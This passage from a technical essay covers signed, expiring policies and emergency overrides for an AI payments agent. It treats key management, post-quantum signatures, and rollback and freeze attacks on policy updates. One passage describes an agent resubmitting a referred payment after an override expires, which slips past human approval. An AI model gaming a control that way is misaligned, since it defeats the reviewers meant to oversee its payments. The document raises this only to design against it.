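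At the bank, compliance staff could hold the targets keys offline under a 3-of-5 rule while a server holds the timestamp key. They could also delegate by giving the sanctions team a key valid only for the sanctions list. Delegation makes signing easier because the enforcement point then accepts a sanctions list signed by either group. If the bank wants both groups to agree, it has to require both signatures.

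Two break-ins in August 2008 show why the location of a key matters. Attackers got into the server that signed packages for Fedora, a version of Linux. The server also stored the key, protected by a passphrase that staff typed on the same machine, so an intruder could have recorded the keystrokes. At Red Hat, a related Linux company, special hardware appears to have kept the key from being copied, but the attackers still used it to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. An offline key would have been safer in both cases, though staff would have had to carry every file to it.

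Samuel and colleagues worked out in theory what an attacker could do with each combination of stolen keys, and built two prototypes. Their analysis applies to policies with little change, since a policy is also a file that has to reach a machine. But they assume that a project's internal procedures are secure, and the AsyncAPI and Bybit attackers succeeded by compromising those procedures.

### Replacing and revoking keys

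The Update Framework's *Security* recommends that trust should expire unless someone renews it. For keys, this means rotation, which is routinely replacing keys even when nobody suspects they have been compromised. If the bank never changes its five keys, a thief can keep each one they steal. After five years, the thief has a 0.23 chance of holding any given key and about a 0.08 chance of holding three or more. If the bank replaces all five keys at the end of every year, the thief has to start again each time, and the chance of holding three or more current keys at any point in the five years falls to about 0.006.

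The bank revokes a key it no longer trusts, either because the key was lost or stolen or because its signer has left. A key with an expiry date stops working on that date without anyone having to act. To revoke it sooner, the root signers publish a new list without it. The enforcement point has to receive that list, so an attacker who can hold back messages can keep a revoked key working for a time. An unused permission also keeps working until somebody removes it, which is how thieves got the last signature they needed at the Ronin blockchain bridge in 2022.

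Without a root role, it is hard to revoke a key safely. Fedora sent its users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had. Anyone holding the old key could have sent their own replacement. Red Hat had no secure way to make its users' machines reject malicious packages that already carried its signature. A bank has the same problem if its enforcement point checks a policy's signature only when loading it, because a bad policy already in force stays in force after the key is revoked. After a theft, the root signers need to revoke the key, and the policy signers need to replace any policies signed with it.

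If a thief holds fewer root keys than the threshold, the remaining root signers can replace the stolen keys in the same way. Once the thief has enough keys to meet the threshold, he can publish lists that look as genuine as theirs, so signatures cannot repair the damage. Samuel and colleagues conclude that recovery then needs another trusted channel, which for an enforcement point probably means an engineer visiting the machine.

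### Rules about who may sign

Signed updates can change a payment limit or the list of people who may sign later updates. If these two kinds of update require different numbers of signatures, the lower number is enough to change the payment limit. For example, if changing the limit takes three signatures but changing the list takes two, two signers can replace everyone else on the list and then change the limit.

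Changing the signers should require at least as many signatures as any threshold that the change can alter, and there is a good case for requiring more. In Bybit's wallet, the owners needed the same number of signatures to replace the wallet's program as to make a routine transfer. If replacement had required one more signature, the disguised transaction would have failed, because the owners thought they were approving a transfer and would have collected only enough signatures for a transfer.

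Ripple tells its customers to treat policy updates as high-risk, because an update can change the policy that governs later updates. In its example, creating, changing or disabling a policy requires approval from two policy operators and one compliance officer, and a later revision requires two compliance officers. The proposer counts as the first approver, so a quorum of two operators means the proposer and one colleague, though someone reading the rule quickly might expect the proposer and two others.

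A strict rule about signers can also lock everyone out. Ripple lists requiring a role that nobody holds as a common mistake, and recommends confirming that enough users exist before the rule takes effect. A signer could also easily confuse two settings in the file format. Ripple's documentation says that an empty list of approval steps makes the system reject every matching request, while omitting the list makes it approve them all automatically.

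A 4-of-5 rule is a reasonable choice for a bank with five root signers. By the earlier arithmetic, it blocks a change about 2% of the time, which matters little when the bank makes such changes only once or twice a year. The bank can also require new signers to sign the list that admits them, so that it knows their keys work before the old keys stop working.

### Lost root keys

Unlike a signer's absence, the loss of a key is permanent. Suppose each of five root keys has a 1% chance of being lost each year, and nobody replaces lost ones. After ten years, the chance that the bank is locked out is 39% under a 5-of-5 rule and about 0.8% under a 3-of-5 rule.

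The bank might not notice for a long time that it had lost its root keys, because its policy signers could go on changing payment limits as usual. It would find out only when it needed the root keys because a signer had left or a thief had taken a signer's key. Testing the root keys once a year would reveal the loss sooner. But every use exposes a root key a little, and Samuel and colleagues advise using them rarely, so a test should take place offline and sign something harmless.

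After a lockout, somebody has to install a new public key by another route, such as a maintenance port inside the machine. Anyone who can use that route can bypass the old root keys, so opening it must require as many people as using those keys does. A manufacturer can avoid this weakness by providing no such route, but then if a root key is lost, nobody can change the list of signers for the life of the device.

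### Forging a signature without the key

Wang and colleagues claim that even an infinitely intelligent AI could only guess at keys. This is true only if there is no practical shortcut from the public key to the private one, and a good enough mathematician, human or AI, might settle whether such a shortcut exists.

Wang and colleagues name Ed25519 and ECDSA among the algorithms suitable for signing rules. Both use elliptic curves, on which the private key is in effect the number of steps from one known point to another. On a 256-bit curve, methods known since the 1970s find that number in roughly 2¹²⁸ operations, whereas trying every key takes up to 2²⁵⁶. At one operation per clock cycle, the eight billion processors that Wang and colleagues imagine would need about three billion years, not the 6 × 10⁴⁷ years they estimate. That is still long enough to keep the key safe.

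Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find a new attack on HAWK, a candidate for a signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a private key in the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions also lost much of their security margin but remained impractical to attack. The model took about 60 hours to find the attack. According to the company blog qtonicquantum, HAWK's designers had known of the attack since June and withdrew the scheme 17 hours after Anthropic published its findings in July. No product depended on HAWK, so the attack did little harm.

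Many organisations are about to depend on ML-DSA, the main signature algorithm in NIST's post-quantum standards. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and it uses grids with extra structure to keep keys and signatures small. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had seen the work two weeks earlier and gave its verdict on the day it was published.

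As CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains, the attack's running time grows roughly as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. With k fixed, this grows much more slowly as n increases than cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA fixes n at 256 and gets its stronger versions by raising k, which sits in the exponent. At the sizes in the standard, the new attack costs far more than older attacks that were already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the smallest version.

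CIRG therefore concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising ML-DSA, and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. It expects the attack to improve soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will make the standard itself easier to break. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

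Other discoveries remain secret. On 2 December, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately told them of findings that affect some cryptography already in use. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's expression of confidence appears to cover only the published lattice work, and that its statement does not name any vulnerable algorithm.

Others have tried to infer which algorithm it is. The National Security Agency told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, and its examples included Ed25519's family and the smaller elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves, including Ed25519 and the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA and the larger curve P-384 might serve as a stopgap, and sees no new concern about ML-DSA. Garrett (2026)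 cautions in *What do we do with keys?* that the agency usually approves one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from its lists is not necessarily insecure. For example, the agency dropped P-256 in 2015, and no attack came to light.

Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* adds some weight to Valsorda's reading. It says the company understands that there has been a substantial advance, using ordinary computers, against at least one widely used public-key system. Mozilla's engineers are assuming that well-funded states could now break such a system. Google and Mozilla both announced a move away from P-256 on 3 December, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The evidence is indirect, but it would be unwise to build a new enforcement point around a 256-bit curve.

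### Public keys in devices that last for years

A broken algorithm defeats most of the precautions above at once. If all five signers use P-256, an attacker who can compute one private key from its public key can compute the others, so the threshold adds little. Rotation does not help, because the new keys have the same weakness. Chips that never release a private key do not help either, because the attacker can compute it from the public key.

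Replacing the algorithm is easy if the enforcement point is a program on the bank's own server, but much harder if it is a payment terminal or a car. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* points out that a device that still trusts an old root key can be deceived with it, even if its maker has issued newer ones. MeriTalk reports that the National Security Agency's instructions include planning to replace hardware where necessary.

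The timing of a key change matters because of the problem Fedora had. A device's maker sends the new public key in an update signed with the old one, which works only while the old algorithm is secure. Once that algorithm is broken, the device can't distinguish the maker's update from a forgery.

Official timetables assumed there was time to replace the old algorithms. Governments gave signatures a later deadline than encryption because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, while a forger gains nothing until forgery is possible. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that US agencies must move the signatures on their most important systems by the end of 2031, and that NIST planned to disallow the old algorithms altogether after 2035. NIST has since promised a faster schedule. Past changes of this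 kind took 10 to 20 years. If an attack that runs on ordinary computers already exists, the extra year for signatures has no justification, and a terminal sold in 2026 with a ten-year life and a fixed P-256 key is a poor purchase.

For new devices, CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and designs that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. A device could check for both an ML-DSA signature and one from SLH-DSA, a standard built on hash functions that the lattice attack does not affect, as Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes. It must require both, because a device that accepts either one is only as strong as the weaker algorithm. Manufacturers may be tempted to accept either so that older equipment keeps working. Two signatures also take more memory and processing, so manufacturers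 have to provide for them before the device is sold.

If a device already in service has a fixed key, its owner can put a newer machine in front of it that checks updates with a sound algorithm and blocks everything else. This protects the device only while attackers cannot reach it by another route, such as a maintenance port or a radio link.

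## Keeping an old policy from passing as the current one

Even if the bank's keys are safe and its signature algorithm is sound, an attacker can get a harmful policy accepted by resubmitting an old one that the bank signed. Suppose version 7 of the payments agent's policy allows payments of up to 2,000. After a wave of fraud, the signers approve version 8, which cuts the limit to 200. Version 7's signature is still valid, because approving version 8 changed nothing that the signature depends on. But it can't show whether version 7 is still current, because that depends on what the bank has signed since.

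The bank could revoke the key that signed version 7, but that would also invalidate everything else signed with the key, so revocation is unsuitable for routine changes.

### Three attacks without a forged signature

In a rollback attack, the attacker makes a system accept a policy that its signers have replaced. For example, an attacker who controls the download server could offer version 7 to an enforcement point that is running version 8. If the enforcement point checks only the signature, it accepts version 7 and the limit goes back up to 2,000. The attacker can pick any old version, so if version 3 allowed 10,000, the attacker can raise the bank's limit to 10,000.

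In a freeze attack, the attacker withholds new policies so that the system keeps treating an old one as current. For example, the enforcement point is running version 7 when the bank publishes version 8, and the attacker answers every update request with version 7. Comparing version numbers does not help, because the enforcement point never receives a version older than the one it has.

In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines genuine files from different dates. Suppose the policy text and the limits are in separate signed files, and the bank switches to cents when it lowers the limit. The new limits file contains 20,000, which the new policy text defines as cents, so the limit is 200.00. An attacker who delivers the new limits file with the old policy text gives the agent a limit of 20,000, ten times what version 7 allowed.

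### The order of the checks

The Update Framework deals with all three attacks through the four signing roles that Samuel and colleagues described, although the current specification calls their release role the snapshot role. Each role's file has a version number and an expiry date. The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot file, which in turn gives the version of each targets file. An enforcement point that uses the framework checks for updates in this order:

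1. It notes the time once and uses that reading for every expiry check, so that a file cannot expire halfway through an update.
2. It starts from the root file it already trusts and fetches newer ones, one version at a time. Each new root file needs enough signatures from the keys in the previous file and enough from the keys it lists itself, so an attacker cannot slip in their own keys. Its version number must be exactly one higher, which blocks a rollback. The newest root file must not have expired, which exposes a freeze.
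3. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signatures, which blocks forgery. A version number lower than the stored one reveals a rollback, and a past expiry date reveals a possible freeze.
4. It downloads the snapshot file, which must match the timestamp file. This blocks mix-and-match. After checking the signatures, it rejects the file if any targets file has gone back a version or disappeared from the list (a rollback), or if the expiry date has passed (a freeze).
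5. It downloads the targets file, whose version must match the snapshot file, which again blocks mix-and-match. It then checks the signatures and the expiry date, as before.
6. It downloads the policy files and compares their hashes with the targets file, which blocks altered or wrong files. It stops reading at the listed size, so an attacker cannot fill its storage with endless data.

If a check fails, the enforcement point discards the new file, stops the update and reports the reason. The mixture of cents and whole units fails at step 6 if one targets file lists both files. If different teams sign separate targets files, the mixture fails at step 5, because the current snapshot file does not list that pair of versions.

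At step 2, the expiry dates of the intermediate root files do not matter, so a device that has been switched off for years can still catch up.

Version numbers make possible what the framework's documentation calls a fast-forward attack. An attacker who briefly holds the timestamp and snapshot keys can sign files numbered 1,000,000, after which the bank's genuine files look like rollbacks. To recover, the root signers replace the stolen keys, and each enforcement point then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files and restarts its version count.

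The numbers also restrict the bank. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, the bank cannot reissue version 7. It has to sign the old text again as version 9.

In step 3, the client stops without an error if the downloaded timestamp file has the same version number as the stored one, since this normally means that nothing has changed. The specification puts this comparison before the expiry check, so an attacker who keeps replaying the stored file would never trigger that check. A general rule elsewhere in the specification forbids clients to trust an expired file, but a programmer who follows only the steps could miss it.

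The Update Framework was built for downloading software, and it does not stop an installed program from running when a file expires. It is meant only to let a client recognise that it may be missing updates, and it leaves the response to the application. An enforcement point therefore has to check before every payment, not only when it looks for updates, that its stored timestamp file has not expired.

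### How long an attacker can preserve the old limit

The protection against freezing is easiest to follow as a timeline. The bank's timestamp files last 24 hours.

- Monday, 09:00: the server signs a timestamp file for the release that contains version 7. It expires on Tuesday at 09:00.
- Monday, 09:05: the signers publish version 8, and an attacker starts blocking all updates to the enforcement point.
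- Monday, 09:05 to Tuesday, 09:00: the enforcement point has an unexpired timestamp file for version 7, so it goes on allowing payments of 2,000.
- Tuesday, 09:00: the timestamp file expires. The enforcement point stops treating version 7 as current and enters its fallback state, which is whatever the bank has configured for a lapsed policy.

Version 7 has outlasted its replacement by 23 hours and 55 minutes. In general, the attacker can keep an old policy in force for at most

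L + e

after the server last signed a timestamp file for it, where L is the lifetime of the file and e is how far the enforcement point's clock is behind. With a clock that is ten minutes slow, version 7 lasts until 09:10 on Tuesday. The attacker gains nothing by recording Monday's file and delivering it late, because the expiry date is a fixed moment and does not depend on when the file arrives.

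This limit holds only if the attacker does not have the timestamp key. With that key, the attacker can sign a new timestamp file for the old release every day until the snapshot file expires. Many servers also hold the snapshot key, and an attacker with both keys can continue until the targets file expires. If the offline signers set that file to expire after 30 days, stealing the two online keys could extend a one-day freeze to 30 days.

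### The price of a shorter lifetime

A day is a long time for an agent to keep paying out 2,000 at a time during a fraud. A shorter file lifetime would reduce that time, but the server would have to sign more often and the bank would have less time to repair the server when it fails. The table assumes that the server signs three times per lifetime and that the enforcement point collects each new file immediately.

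| Lifetime of a timestamp file | Signatures per year | Longest freeze with a correct clock | Shortest signing outage that can cause expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 26,280 | 1 hour | 40 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1,095 | 24 hours | 16 hours |
| 7 days | about 156 | 7 days | 4 days 16 hours |
| 30 days | about 37 | 30 days | 20 days |

The last column gives the worst case, in which the server fails just before it was due to sign. With a 24-hour lifetime, the latest file is then eight hours old and has 16 hours left. With a one-hour lifetime, a failure at night could stop the agent before an engineer has logged in.

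Fetching a key from a safe 1,095 times a year is impractical, so short lifetimes require keeping a key on a networked machine. The deployment advice for Uptane, a version of The Update Framework for vehicles, says that offline keys make frequent renewal cumbersome, while longer lifetimes give an attacker more time for a freeze. It recommends online timestamp and snapshot keys for most uses.

Operators choose very different lifetimes for signed files. Uptane suggests about a day for the files its online server signs and a year for the root file. An example in Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* gives the timestamp file ten days. Toradex's *Offline Signing Keys*, written for customers of a device-update service, recommends one to three years for root files and suggests 30 days for targets files when all updates arrive over the network. Toradex renews files automatically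 while it holds the keys, but customers who take the keys offline have to remember to renew the files themselves.

Some engineers doubt that these protections are worthwhile. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from a project that makes signing tools for open-source software, calls expiring timestamps by far the most controversial part of the framework and says they address a "pretty narrow threat model". An attacker who can no longer pass off an old version can still cut the network connection and let the timestamp expire, so the defence replaces one harm with another. A distributor whose signing job fails for a week may also break the software for every user at once. The article does not recommend the mechanism for most open-source projects, where signing may depend on a small computer under one developer's desk.

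It still describes the tradeoff as probably worthwhile for critical systems that already have staff on call around the clock. For these systems, it recommends renewing two or three times as often as necessary and raising an alert whenever a renewal fails, so that several alerts have to go unanswered before anything stops.

The threat is narrow in that a freeze attacker has to control the update server or the connection to it, and someone with that much access inside a single data centre could often do worse. But blocking an update is much easier than forging one, and encrypting the connection does not prevent blocking. An old policy can also do more damage than old software, because version 7 directly authorises payments that the signers have decided to forbid, while an unpatched program is dangerous only if someone exploits the flaw.

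Updates can also stop without an attacker. According to a bug report on GitHub, one of Sigstore's clients checked for new files only when a user forced it to or when its timestamp file had expired. A reply in a related discussion there confirmed that a client with a stored timestamp file would not detect a replaced key until that file expired, even if the project had replaced the key because it was compromised. Without an expiry date, such a client might never have checked. A better design is to check for updates every few minutes and use expiry as a fallback.

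A policy lifetime of about a day seems worth the trouble for a bank that may have to tighten its limits in the middle of an attack. A small company whose agent sorts email would probably do better with a monitor that alerts someone when an enforcement point falls behind, since a monitor cannot cause an outage, though it also cannot stop the enforcement point from using a stale policy.

### Vehicles that go offline

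A car can spend a month in an underground garage without a connection, and some of its many small computers are too slow to check more than one signature. The Uptane standard adapts The Update Framework to these conditions, mainly by using two repositories. People sign the software in the Image repository with offline keys. The Director repository is an automated server that signs instructions on what each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer installs software only if the two repositories agree on it.

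An attacker who takes over the Director can therefore choose only from software that people have approved. That includes old software, so each entry can also have a release counter, and the vehicle rejects anything with a lower counter than the previous one. A bank with thousands of payment terminals could use the same arrangement, with offline signers approving every policy and an online server deciding which terminal gets which one.

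The smallest computers in a vehicle may check only the time and the Director's list. The second repository doesn't directly protect them, and a thief who has the Director's targets key and can send messages inside the vehicle could install malicious software on them. According to Uptane, these computers also have no truly secure way to revoke a key.

Vehicles also send the manufacturer reports in which each computer signs a statement of what it has installed, the latest time it can verify and any attack it has detected. Each statement includes a number that changes every time, so that nobody can replay an old report. The manufacturer can use these reports to find vehicles that have stopped receiving updates. A missing report from a car is weak evidence of a problem, but if a payment terminal that normally connects every hour stops reporting, that is a good reason to send someone to look at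 it.

Version numbers alone cannot stop a device that has been offline for a long time from accepting an outdated update. *RFC 9124*, a document by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz on firmware updates for small connected devices, describes an attacker who offers such a device an update newer than the one it has but older than the latest release. A payment terminal that went into storage with version 5 would accept version 7, since 7 is higher than 5 and the terminal has no way to detect that version 8 exists. The document's remedies are an expiry date together with a secure clock, or confirmation before installation. A person can confirm by checking the expiry date on a screen, but if that person may be the attacker, the device must get confirmation from a trusted server.

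No policy lifetime suits a device that is often offline, because the device cannot tell whether an attacker is blocking its connection or there is simply no signal. If a terminal's policy stays valid through a month without a signal, an attacker who blocks updates can also keep the old policy in use for a month. Vehicles partly avoid this problem because expired files stop a car from installing software but not from driving. A payments agent, however, still has to handle the next payment after its policy expires.

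Moran and colleagues also advise that the last update a device will receive, for example when its maker stops issuing updates, should have no expiry date. That is sensible for a thermostat, but a machine that approves payments should probably stop once nobody is left to change its rules.

### How a device learns the time

An expiry date is only as reliable as the clock the enforcement point checks it against. A working quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day, which hardly matters here. Large errors come from a dead battery that resets the date, a mistaken setting or an attacker.

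A slow clock makes old files look current. If the bank's clock is three days behind, the 24-hour limit on a freeze becomes four days. A fast clock makes files expire early. If the clock is six hours ahead, each timestamp file lasts only 18 hours, and the bank has ten hours to repair a failed signing server instead of 16. If the clock is more than 24 hours ahead, the enforcement point rejects every new timestamp file, and the agent stops working normally although nothing else is wrong.

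Most machines correct their clocks over the network. Uptane recommends the standard Network Time Protocol with an extension that authenticates the replies, because anyone on the connection could otherwise supply a false time. It also permits Roughtime, a protocol in which servers sign the time they report and which is accurate enough for checking expiry dates. Uptane advises against satellite positioning signals because the civilian ones are unprotected and attackers often imitate them. In a vehicle, a small computer without a secure clock gets the time from the main computer. Uptane (2022) removed its own time server from the standard and left manufacturers to choose any reliable source.

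Signed time adds another key to protect. Anyone who steals the time source's key can sign a date far in the future, which makes every file look expired, or a past date, which helps a freeze attack. Uptane limits the second attack by having vehicles refuse any time earlier than one they have already accepted from the same key. But this rule makes the first attack harder to undo, because vehicles then reject the correct time as earlier than the false one. To recover, the manufacturer has to replace the time source's key in the root file, which causes the vehicle to reset its clock and accept a new time.

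The Update Framework's specification suggests that applications may need a way to declare that their clock is wrong, because many users' clocks are. Such a setting would avoid needless failures, but it would remove the protection against a freeze.

### Counters, signed time and live answers

A monotonic counter is a stored number that can only go up. If the enforcement point stores the highest policy version it has accepted, it can refuse version 7 after accepting version 8 without knowing the date. The number should be stored in hardware that prevents anyone from lowering it. If it is in an ordinary file, an engineer who restores the machine from last week's backup also restores last week's number, and version 7 becomes acceptable again. A newly installed server has no number, so it needs a recent one before it goes into service.

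A counter cannot stop a freeze because it does not show that a newer policy exists. The bank therefore needs signed time as well, but it must also keep the counter. At noon on Monday, the timestamp file for version 7 has not yet expired, so an attacker could replace version 8 with version 7 on an enforcement point that checked only the date. Moran and colleagues allow a date to serve as the sequence number, but devices must then use it only to put updates in order, because it does not show the current time.

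An enforcement point without a reliable clock could instead ask a server for the current policy version. It sends a random number, and the server signs that number together with the version. An attacker cannot have recorded the answer earlier, because nobody knew the number. The enforcement point needs only a timer that measures how long ago the last answer arrived. This works well inside a bank, but it requires a live connection and a signing key that is kept online, and the enforcement point has to ask again after a restart.

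Sigstore issues certificates that last ten minutes and uses a timestamp to check that a signature was made within that period. The timestamp shows when the file was signed, but not whether the file is still current.

### What existing software checks

The documentation for Open Policy Agent, whose signed bundles could carry the bank's rules, describes no protection against rollback or freezing. None of the program's three checks on a signed bundle tests its age, and the format has no expiry field. Each bundle can have a revision, but this is only a label, such as the identifier of a code change, and the documentation mentions no rule that a new revision must be later than the old one. If the bank's server offered the signed bundle for version 7 after version 8, the bundle would pass all the documented checks and the program would activate it.

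If the program cannot reach the server, it keeps using the bundle it has. It can also save that bundle to disk and reload it after a restart. Both features let the program keep making decisions during an outage, but they also let an attacker who blocks the connection freeze the policy indefinitely.

One signature covers every file in a bundle, which gives some protection against mix-and-match within that bundle but not across bundles. If the compliance team publishes the policy in one bundle and the sanctions team publishes its list in another, the documented checks do not tie their versions together, and according to the documentation, the bundles may load in any order. Small data updates, called delta bundles, do not support signing.

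The bank can add some of what is missing. A bundle can include extra information that the rules can read and the signature covers. The bank could put an expiry date there and write a rule that refers every payment to a person once the date has passed. It would then have to issue a new bundle before each expiry date, even when no rule had changed. To stop a rollback, it could write its own verification extension that records the highest version so far, or download bundles through The Update Framework before passing them to the program. Petrov (2026) describes an Update Framework repository, set up for Sigstore, on the blog of another policy engine, Kyverno.

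agentkernel, an open-source program that isolates AI coding agents, comes closer to what a bank needs. Its signature covers the version number and expiry date along with the policy, so nobody can extend an old policy by editing the date. But the expiry date is optional, the code compares version numbers only if the calling program supplies a minimum, and it trusts the machine's own clock. A user who leaves out both options gets no more protection against old policies than Open Policy Agent gives.

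Even a mandatory date gives no protection if the code doesn't check it properly. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) records a low-severity flaw in a Sigstore library that did not compare signing times with the period in which certain long-lived keys were valid. Someone with an expired key could still sign files that the library accepted. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Sigstore/Verify package* (2026) describes a related flaw in another Sigstore library, which sometimes took the time from a field without cryptographic protection, so an attacker could choose the time used in the check. Before relying on expiry, a bank should test how its enforcement point handles an expired policy and a wrong clock.

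## What counts as an emergency override

An emergency override is a signed rule that takes precedence over part of the base policy for a limited time. The bank expects an override to reach its expiry date. An ordinary policy also has an expiry date, which protects against stale copies, but the bank expects to replace the policy before then.

Suppose fraudsters start persuading the bank's customers to send money to newly opened accounts. The bank could respond with this override for the payments agent:

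| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Payments to anyone the customer first paid less than 30 days ago |
| Rule it displaces | The limit of 2,000, which becomes 200 |
| Reason | Fraud involving newly opened accounts |
| Signers | Three of the five policy signers |
| Start | Monday, 10:00 |
| Expiry | Tuesday, 10:00 |
| Precedence | Above the base policy; if another override sets a different limit, the lower one applies |

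The signature has to cover every field, including the expiry date. The enforcement point doesn't use the stated reason, but anyone deciding whether to extend the override needs it to judge whether the emergency is over. The file should also name the base policy version the signers worked from. If the policy switched to cents, as in the mix-and-match example, the limit of 200 would become 2.00.

Some published designs have similar fields. *Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network* describes emergency access to patient records, in which an emergency team decides how long the emergency lasts, sets the start and end of access, and reviews the list of data that staff want to see. The design also shows why precedence needs its own field. One rule gives staff read-only access in an emergency, but the conditions for adding treatment information include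 that rule, so taken literally they prevent staff from adding it.

### How an override combines with the base policy

The base policy sets two conditions, an amount of at most 2,000 and a risk score below 0.70. With overrides in use, the enforcement point handles each payment as follows:

1. It checks the clock and ignores any override that has not started or has expired.
2. It checks whether the payment falls within the scope of each remaining override.
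3. If it does, the enforcement point swaps the displaced condition for the override's version and keeps the other conditions.
4. It sends the payment if all the resulting conditions hold, and otherwise refers it to a person.

Three payments show the effect:

| Payment | Monday, 09:00 | Monday, 15:00 | Tuesday, 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 to a payee first paid ten days ago, score 0.35 | Sent | Referred | Sent |
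| 900 to a payee first paid three years ago, score 0.35 | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| 150 to a payee first paid ten days ago, score 0.75 | Referred | Referred | Referred |

The override changes only the first result. The second payment is outside its scope, and the third fails the risk condition, which the override leaves in place.

The third payment would have gone out if the compliance officer had written the override as a complete rule, such as "the agent may send up to 200 to a recent payee". That rule would have outranked the whole base policy without mentioning the risk score, so an override meant to tighten the policy would have loosened it.

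An agent may also be able to wait for an override to end. If the enforcement point refers the payment of 900 to a person at 09:55 on Tuesday, the agent can submit it again at 10:05 and send it without approval. To prevent this, the bank should keep a referred payment with the reviewer until the reviewer decides.

### Other departures from the base policy

The bank could have lowered the limit to 200 with an ordinary policy update. The agent would have treated the payments the same way on Monday, but the limit would have stayed at 200 until the signers approved another update. An override expires, so the old limit returns even if everyone forgets to restore it.

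A standing exception is a permanent part of the base policy, such as a rule that lets the agent pay one employer's wages above the usual limit. If the bank signs the same override at the end of every month, it should probably write a standing exception instead, so the signers can consider the permanent rule openly.

A shutdown stops the agent altogether. An override that sets the limit to zero comes close, but the enforcement point keeps running and still refers payments to people.

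Break-glass access requires a justification, logging and later review, according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*. A clinician who uses it knows which patient needs help, but the signers of an override decide once, and the enforcement point then applies their decision to thousands of payments they have never seen.

People also use "override" to mean reversing a single decision. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) calls for authorised people to be able to supervise, validate or override every critical decision. For example, a supervisor can release one blocked payment without changing the rules for the next.

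### When two overrides conflict

On Monday afternoon, a flood damages part of the country. The bank signs a second override, which for three days raises the limit to 5,000 for payments to listed repair firms. A customer then asks the agent to pay 1,000 to a listed firm that she first paid last week. The flood override allows this payment, but the fraud override limits her to 200.

When two overrides conflict, the bank could apply the newest, but then the result would depend on which emergency it dealt with last, and re-signing an old override could change it. The bank could give each override a priority number, but every team would be tempted to choose the highest. If the bank applies the stricter limit, the order of signing doesn't matter and mistakes usually do less harm. But flooded households have often never paid a repair firm before, so a stricter limit on first-time payments would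 stop the flood override from helping many of the people it was meant for.

A better approach is to load an override immediately if it tightens the rules, and to apply the stricter limit wherever it overlaps with another override. An override that loosens the rules should load only if its signers have decided which override takes priority in every overlap. The signers of the flood override would have to decide whether it outranks the fraud override for listed repair firms, and the enforcement point would reject the file until they did.

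Overrides can be harmful in combination even when they don't directly conflict. Suppose the fraud model also fails, and the bank signs the override from the first section, which lets the agent send up to 500 without a risk score. That override displaces the risk condition, while the fraud override displaces the amount limit, so both can apply to the same payment. The agent can then send 150 to a recent payee without a score during a fraud wave. The signers of each override may have assumed that the other safeguard was working. They should test a proposed override together with all active ones.

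Ordinary rules can overlap too. In Mavračić's payments rules, a small, low-risk payment to a familiar payee matches the rule that allows it. If there is also a location mismatch, the payment also matches the rule that sends it to a supervisor. Mavračić suggests priorities for ethical obligations but doesn't say which of these two rules takes priority.

### Tightening and loosening

The fraud override needed three signatures, but a bank that is quickly losing money may not want to wait for them. Qin and colleagues already let an agent tighten its own limits without approval.

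An override loosens the rules if it lets the agent send even one payment without a person's approval that would otherwise have needed approval or been refused, whatever else the override restricts. It also loosens them if it changes a refusal into a referral, because a person can then approve the payment. An override that does neither counts as tightening the rules.

The argument for requiring fewer signatures to tighten goes like this:

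1. A tightening override cannot let the agent send anything that the base policy would have stopped.
2. The harm that the policy guards against comes from payments that go out.
3. A mistaken tightening causes only a delay, and the bank can undo it.
4. Collecting more signatures takes time, and the fraud continues meanwhile.

Therefore one signer should be enough.

The first premise is true by definition, but the second doesn't hold when people depend on the system to act. A customer may need to pay a hospital deposit tonight, or a small employer may need to pay wages before a holiday. Referring these payments to a person helps only if enough reviewers are available.

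For example, suppose the bank's reviewers can handle 300 payments a day and normally receive 200. If the override sends them another 2,000 during its 24 hours, 1,900 payments will still be waiting when it expires, and the last of these will wait more than six days. Because expiry doesn't clear the queue, the third premise is doubtful too.

In medicine, an override that tightens a policy can do harm. The targets in Mavračić's example policy for a medical triage assistant are for clinicians to take over referred cases within a median of 15 minutes and later judge at least 90% of the referrals to have been necessary. An override that referred every case would count as tightening, but a patient with chest pain would then wait behind people with sprained ankles. Refusing access to information can also do harm. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues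 that clinicians need to be able to bypass access control in an emergency, when the availability of information matters more than privacy.

A thief could also benefit from a tightening override. Suppose the agent may freeze an account when it detects fraud. An override that forbids freezing leaves the agent with fewer permitted actions, so a simple count would classify it as tightening, even though it would help a thief who was emptying accounts. A thief is about 200 times as likely to obtain one signature out of five as three, by the arithmetic in the section on keys.

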